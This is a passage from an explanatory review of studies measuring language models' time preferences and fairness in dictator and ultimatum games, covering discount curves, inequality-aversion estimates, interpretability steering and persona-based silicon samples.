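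The hyperbolic formula allows a preference to reverse as time passes. With k = 0.2 a day, $110 tomorrow is worth 110/1.2 = $91.67 today, which is less than $100 now. Delaying both payments by 30 days reverses the order, because $100 in 30 days is worth 100/7 = $14.29 today and $110 in 31 days is worth 110/7.2 = $15.28. Someone with this discount rate plans to wait for the $110, then changes her mind when the thirtieth day arrives. An exponential discounter compares $110 with $100 × (1 + δ) in both cases, so her preference never reverses.

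Experimenters estimate a discount curve from indifference points, the pairs of dated amounts that a chooser values equally. Suppose a price list offers a model $1,000 now or a rising sum in one year. If the model starts to wait at about $1,250, a dollar in a year is worth 1,000/1,250, or 80 cents, now. Repeating the procedure at other delays gives the rest of the curve. A single delay can't distinguish the formulas, since δ = 0.25 and k = 0.25 a year both fit this answer, but longer delays can. These are the later amounts that each formula makes equal to $1,000 now:

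| Delay | Exponential, δ = 0.25 | Hyperbolic, k = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $1,250 | $1,250 |
| 2 years | $1,563 | $1,500 |
| 5 years | $3,052 | $2,250 |
| 10 years | $9,313 | $3,500 |

The exponential column is compound interest at 25%. The hyperbolic column is simple interest, a flat $250 for every year of waiting.

### Early results: impatient models

Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, offered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a choice between 1,000 tokens in one month and a larger number later. The tokens were an invented currency, which let the researchers ask the same question in 22 languages. The extra delay ran from one month to three years, and the extra tokens amounted to annual interest of 5% to 200%. To prevent refusals, the researchers wrote a reply for the model in each conversation in which it had already agreed to take part.

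GPT-3.5 chose the later reward 22% of the time, and the interest rate made no difference. The later reward was 27,000 tokens at the highest rate and longest delay. The size of a reward did affect GPT-3.5's choices when both rewards arrived at the same time, so Goli and Singh conclude that it compared rewards by time first and by amount only when the times were equal. This description is only approximate, because a chooser who strictly followed that rule would never take the later reward. Still, no discount rate can describe choices between earlier and later rewards that don't depend on the amounts.

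GPT-4 responded to the interest rate but was still very impatient, choosing the later reward only 16% of the time. Its estimated discount rate was above 100% a year in all 22 languages, while the human studies that Goli and Singh cite all found rates below 100%. When they replaced tokens with US dollars, the discount rate in English was 119%, compared with 4% to 30% in comparable studies of people. Asking GPT-4 to think step by step and explain its choice made it choose the later reward more often, 34.5% of the time, though many of the estimated discount rates stayed above 100%.

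Patience also varied with the language of the prompt. GPT-4 chose the later reward 29% of the time in Malay and 5% in Russian. Some researchers have found that people save more if their language, like German or Mandarin, lets them describe the future in the present tense. GPT-4's answers fit that pattern, with a discount rate of roughly 180% a year in such languages and 210% in the others. This is weak evidence that the model had absorbed a real difference between groups of people, because a GPT model translated the prompts, the ranking of languages changed considerably between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the confidence intervals for the two groups of languages overlapped when GPT-4 explained its choices.

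Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, had nine models from the same period choose between up to $1,000 now and $1,000 after a delay of one month to 50 years. Only three passed a competence test, which required them to prefer some money to none and to value the $1,000 less the longer it was delayed. Ross and colleagues then fitted those three models' choices to the hyperbolic formula, which Richard Thaler was among the first to suggest for people, in 1981. All three discounted the future more steeply than human subjects had.

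Ross and colleagues call this irrational, though they grant that economists have not agreed on a rational discount rate. A high rate could simply be a preference, but it is hard to defend for anyone who can borrow. Someone offered $100 today or $200 in a year can choose the $200 and borrow $160 against it at 20%, which gives them more to spend today than the $100 would.

### Hyperbolic curves in larger models

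*Utility Engineering* gave models, including GPT-4o, a wider range of choices between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after 1 to 60 months. It estimated an indifference point for each delay and checked which discounting formula matched the points. For GPT-4o, the hyperbolic formula fitted closely and the exponential one poorly. As model size increased, the hyperbolic fit improved and the exponential fit worsened. The comparison excludes models whose answers did not produce a consistent discount curve.

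How much a model values the future depends on its discount rate as well as the shape of its discount curve. The researchers infer that larger models place considerable weight on the future because a hyperbola flattens out at long delays. But a hyperbolic discounter with k = 2 a year values $1,000 in five years at $91, while an exponential discounter with a rate of 10% a year values it at $621.

It is also unclear whether these models would reverse their preferences when both payments are delayed, as people who discount hyperbolically do. No question tested this, because the first option was always $1,000 now. The hyperbolic formula is the same as simple interest, so a model that requires a fixed extra sum for each month of waiting would produce a perfect hyperbolic curve. If it counted only the months between the two payments, it would give the same answer whether the first payment came today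 or in a year. Larger models may have learned the human bias toward immediate rewards, or they may be using a rough rule for interest that ignores compounding. Delaying both payments would distinguish these explanations.

### Small models and small sums

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) obtained much less orderly results. They tested Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 models, several both with and without reasoning, on choices such as $11 today or $25 in a week. The sums ranged from $6 to $85 and the delays from one week to six months. They used the answers to estimate how a model's chance of waiting depended on the delay and the premium, the percentage by which the later payment exceeded the sooner one.

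Under any standard discount function, a longer delay makes waiting less attractive and a larger premium makes it more attractive. Most of the models did not show this pattern. When Qwen3-4B reasoned before answering, it seemed to require a smaller premium for a longer delay. The same model followed expected value closely when choosing between gambles and sure amounts, so difficulty comparing numbers does not alone explain this result. The slightly larger Qwen3-8B did show the expected pattern, although turning its reasoning on or off changed the premium it required.

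These results probably don't contradict the smooth curves in *Utility Engineering* by much. Tak and colleagues report every model, including those with no sensible curve, which the earlier comparison excluded. All but one of their models are also small, and the hyperbolic formula had fitted small models worst. Size can't be the whole explanation, though, because the clearest discounting came from Qwen3-8B and not from the far larger Llama 3.1 70B.

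The menus differ too. Among the pairs that Tak and colleagues separated by two to six weeks, the least generous offer was $7 instead of $6 for waiting six weeks, equivalent to about 280% annual interest. Anyone with an ordinary human discount rate would wait in all of these questions, so her answers couldn't be used to measure how delay affects her. Another part of the menu had premiums as low as 2%, but a patient model would still have faced few hard choices. A menu that runs from $500 to $30,000 covers almost any discount rate. Giving both menus to the same models would show how much of the disagreement comes from the questions.

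The wording of the prompts is a less likely explanation. Tak and colleagues told the models to weigh the payoff of waiting against the length of the wait, which should have made it easier to respond to both. *Utility Engineering* only asked the models which of two states of the world they would prefer.

### Telling a model to be patient

In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether instructions could change a model's time preference, since an assistant may have to plan for patient or impatient users. They used a price list of eight questions, each offering a choice between option A, paid in one week, and option B, paid in four weeks. Option B was always 20 cents, while option A fell from 20 cents to 13 over the list. The model had to reply with only the number of the question at which it would first switch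 to B. The prompt told it to be future-oriented in some runs and present-oriented in others.

Only two of the twelve models, the reasoning models DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini, changed their answers by nearly as much as the list allowed. They also became more patient when told to act as a finance minister and less patient when told to imagine a national disaster. Some other models, including GPT-4o, moved in the wrong direction. Grok-3 and Gemma gave the same answer every time, and Llama 3.1 8B's answers were so scattered that Mazyaki and colleagues compare the model to a random number generator.

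The response format may explain part of the gap between reasoning models and other models. To answer with a single digit, a model has to compare eight pairs and find the switching point, which is harder without reasoning first. Some of the ten failures could therefore come from misusing the list. Ross and colleagues' competence test would have caught at least some of these.

The list is also too coarse to measure ordinary patience. Even the most patient sensible answer, switching at question 2 to take 20 cents in four weeks over 19 cents in one, shows only that the model's discount rate is below about 140% a year. In one example, DeepSeek's model switched at question 7, which implies a rate of more than 14,000% a year. People would not lend or borrow at that rate, but many would not bother to wait three weeks for an extra nickel. People generally discount small sums more steeply than large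 ones, so a rate measured with cents is a poor guide to decisions about savings.

When the prompt told the two reasoning models to act as an AI, they gave patient answers. Mazyaki and colleagues infer that models which understand time orientation see themselves as future-oriented. Two models are weak evidence for this, and "act as an AI agent" is itself a persona prompt, so the models may have been answering as a fictional AI would.

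### Looking for time preference inside a model

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) looked for what inside Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small model that answers without reasoning, might produce any time preference it has. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers first trained simple classifiers to tell from the activations whether the model was dealing with a short-term or a long-term option. The best classifier, at layer 26, was right 99% of the time.

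A classifier can detect information that the model never uses, so the researchers also intervened on the activations to test which ones affect the model's choices. In activation patching, an experimenter runs the model on two prompts, for example with different deadlines, copies one component's activations from the first run into the second, and checks whether the choice changes. This method and several others that need less computation pointed to layers 17 to 35, with a component in layer 24 among the most important. In these layers, the activations for time spans from seconds to centuries formed clusters ordered by length. The activations for short-term and long-term choices separated cleanly only at the markers between the user's message and the model's reply, which suggests that the model chooses an option just before it starts to write.

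The researchers then tried to change the preference by adding a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers, to the model's activations. At layer 22, this multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4. Reversing the vector favored short-term answers. The model's free-form writing also changed, dealing with emergencies when steered toward the short term and discussing strategy when steered toward the long term. Stronger steering made the text worse. The vector worked much less well at layer 26, where the classifier had been most accurate, so the classifier's accuracy did not identify the best layer for steering.

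These interventions are good evidence that the layers affect choices about the short and long term, but weaker evidence for a dedicated mechanism of patience. The same layers also contained information about the reliability of a chain of reasoning, which is unrelated to patience. A vector that makes a model write about strategy may also be changing the subject the model attends to rather than how steeply it discounts later rewards. Measuring the discount rate with and without the vector would help settle this, as would checking whether the vector also changes choices between gambles.

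#### The same model, patient and impatient

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also gave several models a standard questionnaire of 27 choices between money now and more money later. The estimated discount rate, k, was 0.0016 a day for Claude and Gemini models and 0.0025 for Qwen3-4B, compared with 0.013 for ordinary human subjects. $100 in 100 days is worth $43 today at the human rate and $86 at the Claude and Gemini rate. These models look far more patient than people, whereas Goli and Singh had found the opposite, as had Ross and colleagues.

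But a second method gave a different result for Qwen3-4B. The researchers adjusted the later amount in each of the 27 questions, up to 20 times the immediate one, until the model changed its answer. The median k was now 0.018, seven times the questionnaire figure and higher than the human one. When the model wrote an explanation before choosing, it changed its answer on only 10 of the 27 questions. In one case it chose $31 today over $620 in a week, and its explanation was that immediate access to money is useful. Some explanations did not match the choice. In a run with a persona prompt, the model wrote that it would prefer $14 today and then chose to wait.

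In another experiment, thirty models chose between $20,000 in six months and $100,000, $300,000 or $500,000 in ten years. When the prompt said that only the next one, two or five years mattered, the ten-year option paid too late to count, so $20,000 was the right choice however patient the model was. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always chose correctly. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the model whose layers the researchers had mapped, was right about half the time because it mostly took whichever option was listed first.

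Without a deadline, the leading models usually waited. Opus 4.7 chose the ten-year option 94% of the time and GPT-5.4 chose it 88% of the time. Sonnet 4.6 chose it 55% of the time, but this result was nearly all position bias. It waited in 94% of cases when the six-month option was presented first and in 17% when the ten-year option was presented first.

GPT-5.4 waited for $100,000 in 62.5% of cases and for the larger sums every time. Growing $20,000 into $100,000 over those nine and a half years takes a return of about 18% a year, so GPT-5.4's discount rate must have been below that in most cases. The long delay accounts for some of the large apparent drop from GPT-4's 119%. A hyperbolic discounter with k = 1.19 a year would also wait for anything above about $162,000, so only the choices about $100,000 suggest that GPT-5.4 is more patient.

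### What a delay means to a model

People have reason to prefer money sooner because they can spend it and do not have to get through a wait. A language model does not spend money or live through the delay, and a later run will usually not know that a payment was due. It therefore has no reason to prefer money sooner, and if it cares about the amount at all, it should always take the larger sum. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 nearly always took the smaller, sooner one, so something other than their own circumstances must explain their answers.

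The models' explanations suggest several sources for their answers. When Mazyaki and colleagues asked DeepSeek's model how it knew its answer, it replied that it had no sense of time and no use for money, and had modeled how people commonly decide. Grok calculated with a weekly discount rate, although it got one of the exponents wrong. Gemini and Qwen models often declined to state a preference. In Goli and Singh's experiment, GPT-4 cited urgent needs, other investments and the risk of not being paid, and it mentioned that risk more often as the delay grew. These are all good reasons for a human to take the money early. When Tak and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B a simpler question, whether it preferred $20 or $30, it reasoned at length that an AI can't receive money and should therefore be indifferent, but then chose the $30.

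Such explanations may not describe what produced the choice, as the mismatched ones from Qwen3-4B show. Still, a fitted discount rate could reflect at least three things: impatience (the model's own or copied from people), interest-rate arithmetic, or advice suited to a human user. The model's own impatience is the hardest to reconcile with the evidence, because the same model can seem more patient than people by one method and less patient by another. Copying people would explain the hyperbolic curves but not the rates, which fall both above and below the human range. Arithmetic fits GPT-5.4's choices fairly well, since the model was more willing to wait when the return was higher and always waited for returns that no ordinary investment could match.

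An experimenter could test these explanations by adding one fact to the prompt. If the later payment offers 10% a year, a model doing arithmetic should wait when banks pay 5% and take the money now when they pay 15%. A model giving advice should change its answer if the user's rent is due tomorrow. To look for a preference that belongs to the model, the experimenter would need a reward other than money and a delay that would leave the model worse off in some way. An AI agent might face such a choice when it can either finish a task quickly or work another hour on tests that would prevent a failure next month.

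## Fairness: dictator and ultimatum games

A language model has no use for money, so it has no reason to keep it for itself, just as it has no reason to want it sooner. Most models divide money about equally when prompted to share it, and many give away more than people do. But a model loses nothing by giving away imaginary dollars, so even a generous split may not show that it would give anything up for fairness.

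### The two games

In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other must accept the division. In the ultimatum game, the second player can refuse the offer, and then both players get nothing. If both players care only about their own money, a dictator keeps everything and a proposer in the ultimatum game offers the smallest possible amount.

People share much more than they would if they cared only about their own payoff. *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2025) cites a 2011 review in which human dictators gave away about 28% on average. *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) summarizes research in which ultimatum proposers offer slightly more than 40% on average and most often half. Dictator gifts are the cleaner measure of fairness because the recipient can't reject them, while an ultimatum offer may reflect either fairness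 or fear of rejection.

Fehr and Schmidt's utility function covers both games. It subtracts α for each dollar by which a player is behind and β for each dollar by which she is ahead. With $10 to divide, a responder's α determines which offers she rejects:

| Offer | Value of accepting | Rejects if α is above |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1 − 8α | 1/8 |
| $2 | 2 − 6α | 1/3 |
| $3 | 3 − 4α | 3/4 |
| $4 | 4 − 2α | 2 |
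| $5 | 5 | never rejects |

For a dictator who is ahead, only β matters. Giving away $1 narrows the gap by $2, so her utility changes by 2β − 1. If β is above 1/2, she keeps giving until the split is even, and if β is below 1/2, she gives nothing. At β = 0.6, keeping all $10 is worth 10 − 6 = 4, while an even split is worth 5. The formula therefore never predicts a gift of $2 or $3, although many people make one.

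### Equal splits in open-weight models

For a Federal Reserve working paper, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, gave the dictator game to ten open-weight models. Their version has an unusual rule. The recipient can reject the offer, but the dictator then keeps the whole pot, so a rejection does the dictator no harm. In some prompts the model advised "Player A", the dictator. In others it took the role of Player A in a story told in the third person, or the prompt addressed it directly as the player. These are the average shares it gave away, estimated for answers without a justification:

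| Model | Advising Player A | Acting as Player A | Addressed directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 54% | 51% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 45% | 54% |
| Mistral v0.3 | 44% | 49% | 49% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 35% | 47% | 34% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30% | 44% | 36% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 51% | 29% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 44% | 16% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 45% | 46% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 2% | 20% |
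| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Eight of the ten models gave close to half as Player A, and the size of the pot made almost no difference. But three of those eight, the two Mistral Small models and Llama 4 Scout, advised someone else in the same position to give almost nothing. They may have treated the adviser's job as getting the most for the client.

To check whether the models understood such games, Cook and colleagues also used a version in which the second player chooses who gets which share. In this version, the first player should divide the pot evenly whether selfish or fair, and the models mostly did.

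#### How averse to inequality?

Cook and colleagues then estimated α and β with a random utility model, much as Buchanan and Foster estimated risk aversion. They swap the two labels and report logarithms, but the figures here use Fehr and Schmidt's labels and ordinary numbers. They estimated β at 0.17 for Llama 4 Maverick and between about 1.5 and 3.7 for eight other models. Gemma 3 always gave zero, so there is no estimate for it. They cite human averages of 0.42 and 0.49 for the two parameters and conclude that most of the models are more averse to inequality than people are.

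A β above 1 would be very strange, because someone with β = 2 who was ahead would throw away her own money just to narrow the gap. Fehr and Schmidt ruled out such values for people.

The data also can't determine how large β is, because the formula has three unknowns (α, β and the amount of random noise) and the offers provide only two measurements, which are how quickly offers become rarer below an even split and above it. For Mistral v0.3, the estimates are β = 1.81, α = 1.66 and noise of 0.34, but β = 1.16, α = 0.58 and noise of 0.17 would predict the same probability for every offer. A preference for even splits shows only that β is above 1/2. To estimate how far above, an experimenter would have to vary the price of giving, for instance by making each dollar given worth 50 cents or $2 to the recipient. The raw offers are better evidence that these models are more generous than people,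 since most gave close to half as Player A and human dictators give about 28%.

#### Disguising the game

In another test, Cook and colleagues recast the same payoffs as a currency trade. A trader holds a position worth $100,000 and can offer a buyer a discount. The trader loses the discount if the buyer accepts and sells at full price if the buyer refuses. The trader therefore does best by offering no discount, just as a dictator does best by giving nothing. Offers generally fell toward zero in this version, and both Llama 4 models offered exactly zero.

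Cook and colleagues suggest that the disguise works partly by steering models away from what they know about research on these games. The models' written reasoning supports this, but the disguise also changes what is fair. Two players who must divide a pot have equal claims to it, whereas a buyer has no claim to a trader's holdings. Someone who would split a windfall with a stranger wouldn't sell her shares to a bank at half price. A better disguise would keep the windfall and the equal claims, and change only the wording that makes the game recognizable.

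Persona prompts had less effect. Cook and colleagues had seven models answer as 60 fictional Americans. Differences between the personas explained about two thirds of the variation in Gemma 3's offers but at most 6% in any other model's. Gemma 3, which gave nothing by default, usually gave something when it had a persona. The other models tended to keep their near-equal offers and change the justification. For example, Mistral Small 3.1 offered 45% when answering as an accountant and cited professional values.

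Wang and colleagues found that personas had a significant effect in 36% of their comparisons across several economic games. The two results are compatible, because a persona can detectably shift a model's average answer while explaining little of the variation in its answers.

#### A job search

Cook and colleagues used a standard economic model of job search to test whether the language models were as coherent in a more complex problem. Each day, an unemployed worker receives a benefit and one job offer. She can take the job and earn its wage permanently, or wait for another offer. A more patient worker holds out for a higher wage, so the lowest wage she accepts reveals her discount factor, the fraction of its value that a reward keeps when it arrives one day later.

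A coherent worker rejects every wage below the benefit and accepts every wage above some threshold. Gemma 3 nearly always had a clear threshold, while Mistral v0.3 accepted almost any wage. Nearly all the models sometimes accepted a wage below the benefit. The two reasoning versions of Phi 4 were less consistent than the ordinary version.

The average discount factors were mostly between 0.2 and 0.8, which would make $100 tomorrow worth between $20 and $80 today. Describing the task as a job search instead of the sale of a financial asset raised the estimate by 0.46 for Mistral Small 3.1 and lowered it by 0.38 for Phi 4. Personas made little difference, even for Gemma 3.

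These figures probably don't measure patience. The models were prompted to maximize lifetime income, which leaves no reason to discount later wages except the stated chance of dying each day. A higher chance of dying should make a worker less choosy, but it had no reliable effect on the threshold in seven of the eight models, and OLMo 2 became more choosy. The thresholds varied mostly with the average wage and the benefit. The models seem to have set them by a rough rule based on those two numbers, and the formula then converted the thresholds into discount factors.

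### Offers in the ultimatum game

Araujo and Uhlig had six models play the ultimatum game with pots of $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000. The model played for itself or advised a person, and the other player was a person or another AI. They ran each combination 50 times. They used no personas because they wanted to measure the models' defaults, though they cite studies in which persona prompts made simulated players more human-like.

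| Model | Average offer | Lowest share it would accept | Change in offer when the pot is 10 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 8% | 0.2% | none |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 23% | 12% | +6 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill (32B) | 33% | 16% | −5 points |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 44% | 10% | −9 points |
| Mistral (7B) | 62% | 47% | −5 points |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 68% | 36% | −13 points |

GPT-5 mini comes close to the self-interested prediction in both roles, perhaps partly because of its developer, OpenAI. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models in a repeated version of the game. Anthropic's models offered 40% to 50%, and OpenAI's newest models offered less. The numbers aren't directly comparable with Araujo and Uhlig's, because a proposer who will meet the same responder again has a reason to be generous.

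The averages in the table hide large differences by the model's role and by whether the other player was a person or an AI. With $10 at stake and an AI as the other player, Llama 3.3 offered about 92% when it played for itself and about 20% when it advised a person. DeepSeek's model offered people 27 points more than it offered other AIs, while Gemma 3 offered them 24 points less.

#### Why offer more than half?

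Fehr and Schmidt's formula can't explain an offer above half. A proposer who gives away $7 of $10 gets a utility of 3 − 4α, while an even split gives her 5. Since α can't be negative for someone who dislikes being behind, the even split is always better. Fear of rejection can't explain the offer either, because no responder with these preferences rejects $5.

A proposer might still offer more than half if she wrongly believed that the responder would refuse an even split. The models' explanations often mention the risk of rejection. Mistral, for instance, advised a person to keep $1 and give the other $9 to an AI to be sure of getting something. That looks more like a bad estimate of what the other player would accept than extreme kindness.

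Araujo and Uhlig suspect that training on human feedback makes some models too accommodating. But the two models that offered more than half on average were the two smallest, so they may have understood the game poorly. Llama 3.3 is a better example of generosity because it is much larger and became far less generous when a person's money was at stake. It may give freely only when the money is its own, which it has no use for.

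#### The payoff forgone

Araujo and Uhlig also calculated how much money proposers would forgo by making these offers. They assumed that a human responder accepts any offer of at least 25%, and that an AI responder has the same minimum as the model making the offer. With $10 and a human responder, the most a proposer can keep is $7.50. An even split leaves her $5, so she forgoes a third of that maximum. If she offers $2, the responder refuses and she forgoes the full $7.50.

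| Model | For itself, against an AI | For itself, against a person | Advising a person, against an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 8% | 60% | 96% |
| Mistral (7B) | 11% | 65% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill (32B) | 28% | not reported | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 47% | 77% | 56% |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 65% | 80% | 86% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 96% | 97% | 50% |

Araujo and Uhlig take these losses as further evidence that training makes models too accommodating, but the losses alone can't show that, because a model can lose by offering too little as well as too much. Their explanation may be right for Llama 3.3, which lost 96% of the possible payoff against other AIs by giving nearly everything away. GPT-5 mini also lost 96% when it advised a person playing against an AI, but it did so by offering only about 1% on average. The minimum it would accept itself also averaged about 1%, so a fraction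 of a percentage point decided whether an offer counted as rejected.

The losses against people also depend on the assumed 25% minimum. Real responders differ, and some refuse 30%, so a proposer trying to maximize her average payoff might offer more than 25%.

### Human distributions and neutral rewordings

Wang and colleagues compared answers from four models from 2024 and 2025 with a large set of human answers. As dictators, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-7B gave more than people did. As responders in the ultimatum game, all the models except DeepSeek-V3 would accept less than people would.

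GPT-4o passed a version of the Turing test in every game. The test compares an answer drawn from the model with one drawn from a person to see which is more typical of people. A model can pass by always giving a common human answer, and GPT-4o gave exactly half in all 100 dictator games. Across all the games, the spread of its answers was about a quarter of the human spread, so repeated runs of GPT-4o wouldn't reproduce the variety of answers that a group of people would give.

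Einwiller and colleagues tested how much models' choices in the dictator game depend on wording. They gave eight models ten neutral versions of the question, then varied the system prompt, the amount and the unit, which included bitcoin, liters of water and kilograms of rice. In most conditions, the models usually chose an even split. When they didn't, they mostly gave away more than half, although Qwen2.5-7B was more often selfish. The threat of rejection can't explain these gifts, because the recipient in a dictator game can't refuse the split.

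Claude 3 Haiku stayed close to an even split throughout. Gemini 2.0 Flash was much less stable. It gave away much more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin", and it became more generous as the amount grew, while people become less generous. Short system prompts, such as one that calls the model a helpful assistant, changed little. The long system prompts that DeepSeek and xAI wrote for their own chatbots made several models more generous, including Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini. A company that builds an agent on one of these models could therefore unintentionally change how the agent shares money through its system prompt.

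### A taste, a norm or a familiar game?

A model that splits $10 evenly may prefer equal outcomes, or it may have learned that an even split is the proper answer. It may also recognize the game and reproduce what people do in it.

In Cook and colleagues' experiment, the explanations from both a generous model and a selfish one suggest that they confused the game in the prompt with the better-known ultimatum game. Phi 4 offered 40% and explained that people commonly accept offers of 40% to 50%. That is true of the ultimatum game but irrelevant to this one, where the dictator gains from a rejection. Gemma 3 made the same mistake when it offered nothing, explaining that it was betting the other player would prefer something to nothing.

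Tak and colleagues found that most of their models, like people, rejected unfair offers more often after prompts that induced sadness or disgust. They suggest that the models had learned this from descriptions of the game. Araujo and Uhlig found little sign in models' explanations that the models were copying published results, though they treat those explanations with caution.

An inequality-averse player should favor equality in both roles, but GPT-4o did so only as a dictator. Wang and colleagues found that it always gave away half of $100 in that role, which implies that β, the dislike of being ahead, is above 1/2. As a responder, it was always willing to accept $1. Accepting $1 when the other player keeps $99 is worth 1 − 98α, so α, the dislike of being behind, can be no higher than about 0.01. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, so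 an inequality-averse person would not behave this way, though a good assistant might.

In the dictator game, too, the total is $10 however the players divide it. A model that maximizes only the total could therefore choose any split, and may choose half because it is the obvious number. Horton and colleagues ran sharing games that required a choice between equality and a larger total, and in these GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and DeepSeek leaned toward the larger total.

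Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, asked four models from 2024 for the fairest way to distribute several items among people who value them differently, which makes equality harder to achieve. Suppose Ann values three items at 45, 20 and 35, and Bob values them at 35, 40 and 25. If Ann gets the third item and Bob the first, each has something worth 35, but nobody gets the second item. If Ann gets the first and third and Bob the second, the total value is highest, but Ann has 80 and Bob only 40.

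In one such problem with a single perfectly equal solution, a third of human subjects proposed it. GPT-4o proposed it once in 100 runs, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B never did. This is partly because equal solutions are hard to find. Even when told to care about minimizing inequality, GPT-4o proposed an equal solution only about 17% of the time. But when Hosseini and Khanna listed the possible solutions, GPT-4o chose the equal one more than 60% of the time in each of five problems, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose it more than 70% of the time in four of them.

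Gemini and Llama almost never chose the equal solution, even when they could pick it from a list. Yet Llama 3 70B was among the models that usually gave away half or more in Einwiller and colleagues' dictator game, so its even splits of money evidently didn't come from a general preference for equal outcomes. GPT-4o and Claude chose equality when asked what was fairest, but leaned toward the larger total in Horton and colleagues' games, where they weren't asked this. They seem to have learned that equality is a standard of fairness, and to apply it when asked what is fair.

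Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, looked for the source of this behavior inside Llama-3.1-8B, which gave away 46% under a neutral prompt. They identified patterns of internal activity that differed between a generous and a selfish persona in the dictator game, then shifted the model's activity toward one or the other while it played different games. Shifting it toward the generous pattern raised both the model's offers in the ultimatum game and the minimum it would accept. Together, these changes fit a rule of equal division better than kindness, because a kind responder would accept less.

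The same shift hardly changed the model's answers to three numerical puzzles, so it doesn't alter numerical answers in general. It could still push the model toward "half" whenever a question is about sharing money. The effect carried over from one game to others, which is evidence against the model having memorized a separate answer for each.

A learned norm of equal division explains most of these results, and models probably follow it more strongly when they recognize the games. An experimenter could test this by describing an unfamiliar situation, without mentioning fairness, in which two people have equal claims and an even split would shrink the total. A model that prefers equality should accept a smaller total to get an even split, while one that divides evenly out of habit has no reason to.

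### What people accept from a model

People may want models to behave differently from humans, although comparing the two implies that human behavior is the right standard. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, tested this in two experiments with 2,658 people. Participants rated how socially appropriate various choices were and earned a bonus for matching the most common rating. The bonus encouraged them to report what they thought others would approve of, rather than their own taste.

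In the first experiment, 1,153 people in Britain rated every whole-pound division of £10 in a dictator game. Some read that a person had chosen the division, and others read that a language model had chosen it on a person's behalf. An even split got the highest rating in both cases. But people rated the eight divisions from giving nothing to giving £7 lower when a model had chosen them. On a scale from −1 to 1, the difference was 0.18 for giving £3, about what an average human dictator gives, and 0.21 for giving £4. People would therefore disapprove more of a model that copied human dictators perfectly than of the human dictators themselves.

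The even split also lost 0.20 when a model made it, so people weren't objecting only to unfairness. Some probably disliked leaving such a decision to a model at all. Divisions that favored the recipient lost less on average than those that favored the dictator, and there was no reliable difference for gifts of £8 or more.

The second experiment asked 1,505 people in the United States how appropriate it was to reject offers in the ultimatum game. They objected no more to a model rejecting an offer for someone than to a person doing so. They also found it no more acceptable to reject a stingy offer from a model than one from a person. But they found it more acceptable, by 0.12 to 0.17, to reject an offer above half when it came from a model. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that such an offer seems unfair to the person whose money the model is giving away. By that standard, Mistral's advice to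 keep $1 out of $10 is as much a failure as a selfish offer.

These are judgments about behavior, and people may act differently when their own money is at stake. In an earlier experiment that Niszczota and Antoniou cite, people who played repeatedly were less likely to reject generous offers when the offers came from an AI. The ratings also concern a model acting for someone else, whereas in most of the dictator experiments the model divides its own money. The closest match is the adviser role in Cook and colleagues' experiment, where several models recommended giving almost nothing. That advice earns the client the most money, but people consider that choice inappropriate for a person and even more inappropriate for a model.

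## Personas and simulated replications of human experiments

A researcher can prompt a model to answer as a particular person who has already played the same game, then compare its answer with that person's. This provides a correct answer, which doesn't exist when the model divides money for itself or for a client. Repeating the process for many people produces a silicon sample, a set of model answers used in place of human participants. Comparing these answers with the people's own shows how far a persona prompt can move a model from its default, and whether it moves the model toward human behavior.

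### Building and checking a silicon sample

The researcher starts with a description of a person, such as a 37-year-old man from Dhaka with no university degree and a low income. The researcher then adds the experiment to the prompt, preferably in the words that the human subjects read, and samples an answer from the model. The researcher repeats this for a population of descriptions and compares the answers with human data.

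The two sets of answers can agree on the average, the spread, the treatment effect (how much a change in the experiment changes the choices) or the individual's choice. Suppose people can give a stranger part of $10, and half give $0 and half give $5. When the stranger can see who they are, 70% give $5, so the average gift rises from $2.50 to $3.50. Three imaginary models might compare as follows:

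| | Average gift, unseen | Standard deviation, unseen | Effect of being seen | Average error per person, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | $2.50 | $2.50 | +$1 | |
| Model that always gives $2.50 | $2.50 | $0 | $0 | $2.50 |
| Model that gives $0 or $5 at random | $2.50 | $2.50 | $0 | $2.50 |
| Model that gives $4, or $5 when seen | $4 | $0 | +$1 | $2.50 |

The model that always gives $2.50 matches only the average, and no person gives that amount. The random model also matches the spread, but it wrongly predicts that being seen makes no difference. The last model reproduces that effect exactly, but its average is too high and its answers never vary. All three miss people's gifts by $2.50 on average. Researchers often report this mean absolute error, but it doesn't show whether a model reproduces the variety of human choices or gives the same answer for everybody.

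### The first replications

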